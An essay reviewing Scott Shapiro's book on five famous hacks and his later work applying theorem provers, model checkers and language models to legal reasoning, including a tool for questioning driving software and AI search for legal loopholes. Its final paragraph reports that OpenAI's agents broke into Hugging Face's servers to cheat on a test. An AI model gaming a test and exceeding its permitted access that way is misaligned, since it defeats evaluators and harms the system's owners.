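Shapiro is more interested in why the FBI needed about a year to get the committee to deal with Russian hackers in its network. He argues that both sides behaved sensibly under the rules they knew. International law permits states to spy on each other, so another Russian intrusion was not alarming. The committee also had reason to distrust an FBI that was investigating Clinton's emails. Nobody expected the Russians to publish what they took. Lippard thinks these chapters should be mandatory reading for anyone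 who still doubts that Russia was responsible. The evidence for Russia's responsibility is stronger than the evidence for what the committee was thinking, which Shapiro has to infer.

The last case began with Paras Jha, a Rutgers student who knocked his university's systems offline to get out of a calculus exam. He and two others later built Mirai, a program that took over cameras, video recorders and other household devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. Mirai got in through the devices' default passwords, which anyone could look up in the manuals. In October 2016 a Mirai attack cut off much of the internet for many Americans. The three pleaded guilty, and instead of prison they received 2,500 hours of community service, which they spent helping the FBI catch other hackers. Some of them also spoke to Shapiro's class, along with the agent who had caught them.

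### Why no program can find every bug

In the book's epilogue, Shapiro argues that no program can find all the vulnerabilities in software. His argument goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing.

In 1936 Turing asked whether any general method could determine if a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone has written a checker that is always correct. We can then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program, runs the checker to predict what that program would do if given its own text, and does the opposite. If the checker returns "stops", D runs forever, and if it returns "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts for D, so the checker is wrong about D and cannot always be correct.

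The same holds for security flaws. A program that runs a harmless calculation and then gives away the user's passwords is dangerous only if the calculation finishes. A tool that could always recognize dangerous programs could therefore also determine which calculations finish, which Turing proved impossible.

Shapiro has a second argument from Turing. A computer stores both instructions and information as ones and zeros, even though they seem to be different kinds of thing. This lets one laptop run any program its owner loads onto it, but it also lets an attacker send instructions to a machine that expects information, as Morris did with Finger. In his *Times* essay, Shapiro says that to eliminate this risk we would have to stop computers from "being modern computers".

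Both arguments are sound, but they prove less than Shapiro sometimes claims. He told Carroll that nobody can make an unhackable computer. Turing showed that no single method works for every program, but we might still be able to prove a particular program safe. Lippard makes this point, and adds that engineers can still find many bugs, remove whole classes of them, and use simpler languages for tasks that don't need a computer's full power. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can also be useful. Likewise, modern processors can mark parts of memory as data only, which makes attacks like the one on Finger harder but not impossible. Shapiro's better reason for doubting perfect security is that computers are physical objects with human users. Even a program proven safe can leak secrets through the movements of the phone it runs on, and the phone's owner can still give away the password.

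The book came out before AI systems could find flaws in bulk, so this comparison is mine, not Shapiro's. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, a surge that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. A reader of the book would not have expected such a large technical advance, though Turing's proof never ruled it out. But someone still has to fix the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a VulnCheck review of the AI company Anthropic's public list, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to software maintainers. That looks like an upcode problem, because repairs depend on who has the time, money and duty to make them. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near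 1.4%, which fits Shapiro's view that most hackable things are not worth hacking, but at that rate, twice as many flaws still means about twice as many exploited.

### Changing the rules

Shapiro's most important proposal is to make software companies liable for negligence. Someone who falls off a faulty ladder can sue the manufacturer, but American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are what most victims of bad software suffer. He told Schneider that the United States had also been lenient with carmakers for fear of stifling innovation, until Ralph Nader's campaign in the 1960s led to seat belts. He estimates that a typical American company spends about 2% of its budget on security. Liability would give software makers a reason to spend more, although courts would have to decide what counts as negligent when every large program has bugs.

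He would also divert young hackers into legitimate work. Britain and the Netherlands run hacking competitions and pair offenders with mentors from the security industry, which had an estimated 3.5 million unfilled jobs. He wants cryptocurrency brokers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, to make it harder for criminals to collect their money. He has no remedy for spying between governments, apart from agreements to limit the theft of commercial secrets.

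He gives a California law against default passwords on household devices as an example of a rule that worked. In the interview with Marshall, he says it essentially eliminated the Mirai problem in the United States, because manufacturers did not want to lose such a large market. This seems too strong, since Dietrich (2025) notes that Mirai still exists in many variations in *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, a review for *Cipher*, the security newsletter of the engineering society IEEE. Shapiro does not expect quick results in general, and has said that fixing the upcode "is going to take generations", according to Foundry's *Scott J. Shapiro*.

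Jeffries agrees that hacking is a human problem, but as a self-described lazy and gullible human, he does not find this reassuring. I think Shapiro can partly answer him. Liability puts the burden on companies, and under the California law, as Shapiro describes it, users have to do little more than choose a new password when they set up a device.

### What five hacks can prove

Shapiro wanted to write about 25 hacks, but his agent talked him down to five. He chose hacks that were well known, represented different kinds of attack and had some mystery about them, and he told Marshall's interviewer that he did not "want to draw too much from any patterns". The cases are good evidence that human rules can matter as much as code, but he was right to be cautious, because stories picked for their interest can't show how often that happens.

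The hackers in the book also fit rather badly with Shapiro's claim that most cybercriminals are rational people trying to make a living, on which he partly bases his job programmes. Morris was running an experiment, LaCroix wanted to be famous, and Fancy Bear worked for a government. Dark Avenger was underemployed, but wrote viruses for fun and attention. Only the Mirai group, which sold protection from the kind of attack it carried out, looks much like a business.

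A related weakness is that upcode covers so much of human life that some fault in it will turn up behind any hack. Lippard considers the framework too simplistic and essentially a reduced version of a 1999 one by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who distinguished law, social norms, markets and code. Shapiro groups the first three together as upcode, but anyone choosing a remedy has to separate them again, because a lawsuit, a mentor and a price work in different ways.

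Reviewers mostly liked the book. Dietrich found it "light and entertaining reading" and thought its background stories filled a gap left by scientific papers. It also has 70 pages of endnotes for readers who want the original reports. Diplomatic Courier's *Cyber lions digital tigers fancy bears* recommends it as a middle way between alarmist and specialist books.

The most serious complaint about the choice of cases concerns cyberwar, which Shapiro had set out to understand. He concludes that the danger is exaggerated, a view he repeated at a 2023 event described in FSU Law's *A Conversation with Scott Shapiro on Cyber Espionage*. An attack that works on one system usually fails on another, so disabling a whole country would take enormous effort and luck. He also regards cyberattacks as weapons of the weak, which states use to annoy a stronger enemy without provoking a war, whereas Russia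 sent tanks when it wanted Ukrainian territory in 2022.

Voorhees (2023), a cybersecurity analyst who otherwise admired *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, replies that none of the five hacks caused physical damage. Shapiro could have chosen Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, or the attacks that cut off electricity to thousands of Ukrainians in 2015 and 2016. These are the hardest cases for his view, but they would not refute it, since the power came back and Russia still needed an army.

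## Building and judging AI for legal reasoning

Shapiro taught law students how software breaks in his hacking class. He and the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac also taught another Yale course, Security, Law and Logic, which covered ways to prove that a program won't fail. In his *Lawfare* column of November 16, 2026, Shapiro writes that he "saw the Future" in that classroom while Piskac was lecturing on theorem provers and model checkers. A theorem prover shows that a conclusion follows from stated premises. A model checker searches the states a program can reach for one that breaks a rule. Faulty device drivers, which connect Windows to printers and graphics cards, used to crash many computers, and Microsoft began using a model checker to catch the bugs before the drivers shipped. Shapiro wants to check statutes for bugs in the same way.

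### Grants, a lab and a company

Piskac leads Yale's Rigorous Software Engineering group and works on software verification, according to TU Graz's *Realizing Leibniz's Dream* (2025). Amazon Science lists two research awards to Shapiro for automated reasoning. The first, in 2022, was for formalizing FISA, the American law on foreign intelligence surveillance. The second, in 2023, was for "Democratizing the Law", which added large language models to the logic.

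In July 2024 Shapiro presented the programme at a conference on computer-aided verification, in a talk described in VCLA's *LogicLounge at CAV in Montreal*. The 17th-century philosopher and lawyer Gottfried Leibniz hoped that people in a legal dispute would one day sit down at an abacus and say "Let us calculate!" Shapiro argued that this is now possible for some kinds of law. Piskac gave a talk with the same abstract in Graz in April 2025.

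Shapiro has a commercial interest in this view. A Foundry speaker page for a July 2024 event lists him as chief executive of Leibniz AI, a startup that builds "reliable and transparent legal chatbots". The page for his TalksOnLaw interview, *Law as Code* (2026), describes him as co-founder of a new legal technology company but doesn't name it. It is unclear whether this is the same firm or whether Leibniz AI still operates.

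He also began his advisory post at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, in 2024. According to TalksOnLaw, he worked for the agency's chief AI officer as Special Assistant for AI Ethics until 2025. Foundry describes the job as work on AI security and lists it alongside his post at Leibniz AI.

At Yale, Shapiro co-founded the Legal AI Lab, where students build tools for lawyers. In October 2024, Yale Daily News reported that one student was coding a detector to flag possibly defamatory passages for a lawyer to review. Others had worked on a model for the DocProject, which gives documentary filmmakers free legal help. "Everyone talks so much about AI but no one is actually building it," Shapiro told the paper. In the same article, Jeremy Rodrigues, a law student, complained of a gap between the hype at the school and the technology in use. The lab also hires software specialists. *Yoshiki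 Takashima* describes Takashima's postdoctoral post at the law school, which began in May 2024 and involves building AI systems that reason about law.

Shapiro and Piskac planned a course on law and large language models for spring 2025, with half the places for law students and half for computer scientists. Shapiro had once called a class with that mix the worst he had ever taught. This time he and Piskac meant to pair students from the two fields on practical projects.

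### How a program proves a legal answer

The following example is an illustration, and real plans have many more conditions. Suppose an employer's health spending account reimburses an expense if and only if it was for medical care, the employee incurred it during the plan year, and no insurer has paid it. Write R for "the account reimburses the expense", M for "it was for medical care", Y for "it fell in the plan year" and P for "an insurer has paid it". The rule is then:

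R ↔ (M ∧ Y ∧ ¬P)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

An employee submits a receipt for glasses dated March 12. The date settles Y. The program now looks for two situations that fit the rule and the known facts, one in which R is true and one in which R is false. It finds both, so the facts don't yet settle the claim. It asks whether these are prescription glasses, which the plan's drafters have listed as medical care. If the answer is no, the claim fails and the program needs no more answers. If the answer is yes, it asks whether an insurer has paid.

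If none has, the program searches again for a situation in which R is false. That would require M or Y to be false or P to be true, and each of these contradicts a recorded fact. No such situation exists, which proves that the account must reimburse the glasses. The employee gets the answer together with the rule and the three facts it depends on.

A clerk could do this unaided with three conditions, but the rules Shapiro's company works on, which govern employee benefits under Section 125 of the US tax code, have far more. In *Scott Shapiro Interview*, the written materials for a legal education course based on the 2026 interview, he describes turning such rules into logic and generating a decision tree that reaches the answer with the fewest questions. He compares the result to a calculator for the benefits administrators who apply these rules every day, most of whom aren't lawyers.

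The proof guarantees that the answer follows from the formula, but not that the formula matches the law. If whoever formalized the rule had written "or" where the plan has "and", the program would give wrong answers with valid proofs.

### Questioning a car

A driving program is already code, so it doesn't need to be formalized by hand. This makes it a good test case for using automated reasoning on the legal question of why a car crashed. Lawyers can cross-examine a human driver about what they saw and intended. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), which Shapiro and Piskac co-wrote, presents a tool called soid that lets an investigator put similar questions to a program.

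In the simulated crash, the automated car's log showed another car signalling a right turn. The automated car entered the intersection without the right of way, the other car went straight, and they collided. A careful car, a reckless car or one that set out to cause crashes could have done this. The researchers trained one of each, using the same code but different rewards. They penalized the "standard" car heavily for crashing and rewarded it for speed. They rewarded the "impatient" car only for speed, and the "pathological" car mainly for crashes, so that it resembled a driver who stages accidents for the insurance money.

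The investigator first asks a factual question, such as whether the program decided to move or the brakes failed. The investigator then asks counterfactual questions by changing something in the log, such as the other car's turn signal. A "might" question is whether the car would have behaved in a certain way in at least one of the altered situations, and a "would" question is whether it would have done so in all of them.

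To answer, soid runs the code with symbols in place of the altered values and records the condition for taking each branch. This gives a formula for everything the program could do in those situations. A solver then searches for an exception, as in the reimbursement example. The investigator can use any exception it finds to choose the next question.

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
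|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the signal, and with the other car anywhere within a set range of positions? | No | Yes | No |

The standard car moved because of the turn signal. The impatient car would have moved regardless of the signal. The pathological car ignored the signal but stayed put for some positions of the other car, which is consistent with a car waiting for a chance to hit something. Most answers took under 20 seconds, but those involving a range of positions took two to five minutes because the tool had to explore 19 paths through the code instead of three.

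In a second test, a program that estimated health risks was designed for metric measurements but received pounds and inches. It therefore calculated a body mass index that was far too low and classed a patient as low-risk. Anyone who examined only the program's decision model would have missed the fault, because that model was correct, but the soid tool analyses the whole program.

Judson and colleagues assume that investigators have accurate logs and the code that was actually running, which a manufacturer facing a lawsuit might not hand over willingly. The program also has to be deterministic, and soid could not yet handle deep neural networks, on which many modern systems depend. The test conditions were favourable too, because the researchers had trained the cars to have different motives and knew what to ask. They leave the legal consequences of a finding of recklessness to the law.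 They use a modest notion of intention, in which a car acted "purposely" if its behaviour is consistent with a purpose. Courts judge people in much the same way, because nobody can observe a driver's thoughts.

### What a language model adds

A good language model would very likely get the glasses right. But it generates its explanation as plausible text, just as it does its answer. The explanation may therefore not describe how it reached the answer, and the rule it cites may not exist. Shapiro regards such fabrications as the main weakness of generative AI in law, and he doesn't think keeping "a human in the loop" solves this. In *Scott Shapiro Interview*, he says he wants the user to be able to open each cited source and check that it supports the point.

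In 2024 language models also had trouble with long chains of reasoning. *Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Shapiro and Piskac, started from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which most leading models already scored at least 94%. It automatically joined the problems into logical chains with random branches, some running forward and some backward. Of the four models tested, three got much worse after only a few links. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, held up, and was the only one to do better on backward chains than on forward ones. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems have since proved open research conjectures in mathematics. The case for formal logic in law now depends on whether an outsider can check the answer, and no longer on language models failing after a few steps.

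The two methods also work together when a language model translates the rules into logic and a solver draws the conclusions. Others saw the possibilities before Shapiro. Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, notes that people have long regarded logic programming as well suited to automating law. At Stanford, Kant (2024), in *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI*, reported a "massive leap" from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1-preview in helping to turn insurance contracts into a form computers can process. Formalization then takes less work, but the risk of a plausible-looking mistake moves into the translation, where a benefits clerk is unlikely to spot it.

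### Where formalization works

Shapiro divides legal reasoning into two kinds: applying explicit statutes and regulations, and arguing from precedents. He thinks formal logic suits the first, but he prefers language models for the second because it requires finding patterns across earlier decisions. In securities law, for example, a lawyer often needs to know how the regulator and the courts treated similar facts.

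He warns against formalizing negligence, due process or undue influence over a will, since nobody can list the exact conditions for them and a program based on such a list would only look precise. This is sensible and fits his earlier work. On the planning theory, laws exist to settle questions in advance. Benefits rules do that unusually thoroughly, while "reasonable care" leaves much of the question to the judge. His company works on benefits rules, and his claim that its system is reliable rests on his description of how it works, without published test results.

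The division is also less clear than it sounds. Even a benefits rule contains words like "medical care", and somebody has to decide whether they cover a gym membership that a doctor recommended. Shapiro answers that people must remain free to reject the program's output and argue for another reading. A lawyer can do that, but the administrators for whom he wants to build these tools probably won't unless their employer gives them someone to ask.

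He has high hopes that such tools could help people who can't afford a lawyer, and told the Yale Daily News that AI is "an incredible way of democratizing legal information". He is more cautious about contracts. An AI assistant could explain a website's terms of service, but the user still couldn't negotiate them and would click "I agree" anyway.

### Searching for loopholes

The same solver can also look for facts that satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. The third condition in the reimbursement example mentions only insurers. Suppose the employee's spouse has an account with the same rule. A program searching for a way to claim twice for one pair of glasses would find it at once, because neither account is an insurer. (Real plans generally make employees certify that no other plan has paid.)

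Shapiro calls this dual use inevitable. In the interview, he argues that tools that help people comply with the law will also help them exploit it, and that AI can search contracts and statutes for loopholes at a scale no law firm could match. As an example, he cites the clothing company J.Crew, which used a loophole that human lawyers had found in the wording of its loan agreement to move valuable trademarks out of its lenders' reach.

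The security expert Bruce Schneier had made a similar argument in a 2021 essay and a 2022 book, and there is now some evidence for it. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) quotes a German project that used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law. As far as the researchers know, nobody had recorded any of them before. They published only those they thought would do no serious harm.

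But they also acknowledge that courts block most exploits through interpretation, and this is where the comparison with hacking is weakest. When Morris's worm sent too much text to Finger, the computer ran it regardless of what the programmer had intended. A legal loophole works only if officials accept it, and a judge can decide that a statute doesn't mean what a clever reader says it means. How often judges do this depends on how closely they keep to the text, which varies between courts and kinds of law. Loan agreements like J.Crew's are a good target because courts tend to hold experienced lenders to what they signed.

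A court may also rule too late. In *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, Diakopoulos (2026) describes a paper in which Sadler and Sherburn define a "legal zero-day", named after the software flaws that attackers exploit before anyone can fix them. A legal zero-day is a new discovery about the law that does serious harm to society before any legal process can respond, and that takes a long time to put right. J.Crew would not qualify, because the losses fell on its lenders. Sadler and Sherburn also built a test of how well AI models find such flaws.

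### Objections to treating law as code

Some scholars accept the comparison with software more fully than Shapiro does. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) treats the language of law as a programming language and argues that lawyers can learn from the theory of such languages. By contrast, Fair Observer's *FO Talks* presents law as a human practice that depends on interpretation and intention and is "not merely code." Shapiro could agree with most of this, since he calls law a "social technology" for coordinating large groups, and that description doesn't require every part of law to be computable.

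Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, raises a harder objection about legitimacy, asking whether AI-made law would deserve the standing of human law even if the AI reasoned perfectly. The planning theory offers a partial reply. If a legislature adopts a statute that a machine drafted, officials have still made it part of their plan, so it is law for the same reason as any other statute. This reply helps less when a machine decides cases, because the person who loses is owed reasons.

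According to TalksOnLaw's account of the interview, Shapiro worries that a program's logic may be correct but too complex for people to follow, in which case its reasoning becomes an appeal to authority. This is a problem for his own approach more than for language models, because a computer can check a proof with thousands of steps even when the person who lost the claim can't.

The law professor Corey Rayburn Yung thinks these debates continue much older ones about law, according to the abstract of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Yung on the End of Law* (2026). That seems true of Shapiro, at least, who was arguing about what rules can settle and what they leave to judgment long before he tried to automate any of them. In his first column, of September 30, 2026, he calls the new work "computational jurisprudence".

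### His view of AI risk

At a book event on November 28, 2023, Shapiro called the threat of generative AI to human survival hyperbolic, according to the organizers at FSU Law. Their report does not give his reasons. He also argued at the event that people exaggerate cyberwar.

By 2026 Shapiro was openly worried that AI would displace lawyers ("We'll become babysitters to our own replacements") and help well-resourced clients get around the law. He neither repeated nor retracted his 2023 remark about extinction when he raised these concerns, so there is no good evidence that he has changed his mind about it.

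AI has changed a great deal since 2023. In a law blog post, *It Can Kill Us All, So We Will Build It*, Krishnamurthi (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a difficult test. He finds the case for extinction risk compelling and adds that governments might build dangerous AI on purpose, as a deterrent. The incident makes a remark about the chatbots of 2023 a poor guide to what Shapiro, or anyone else, should think of the systems of 2026, though it doesn't prove that AI threatens human survival.
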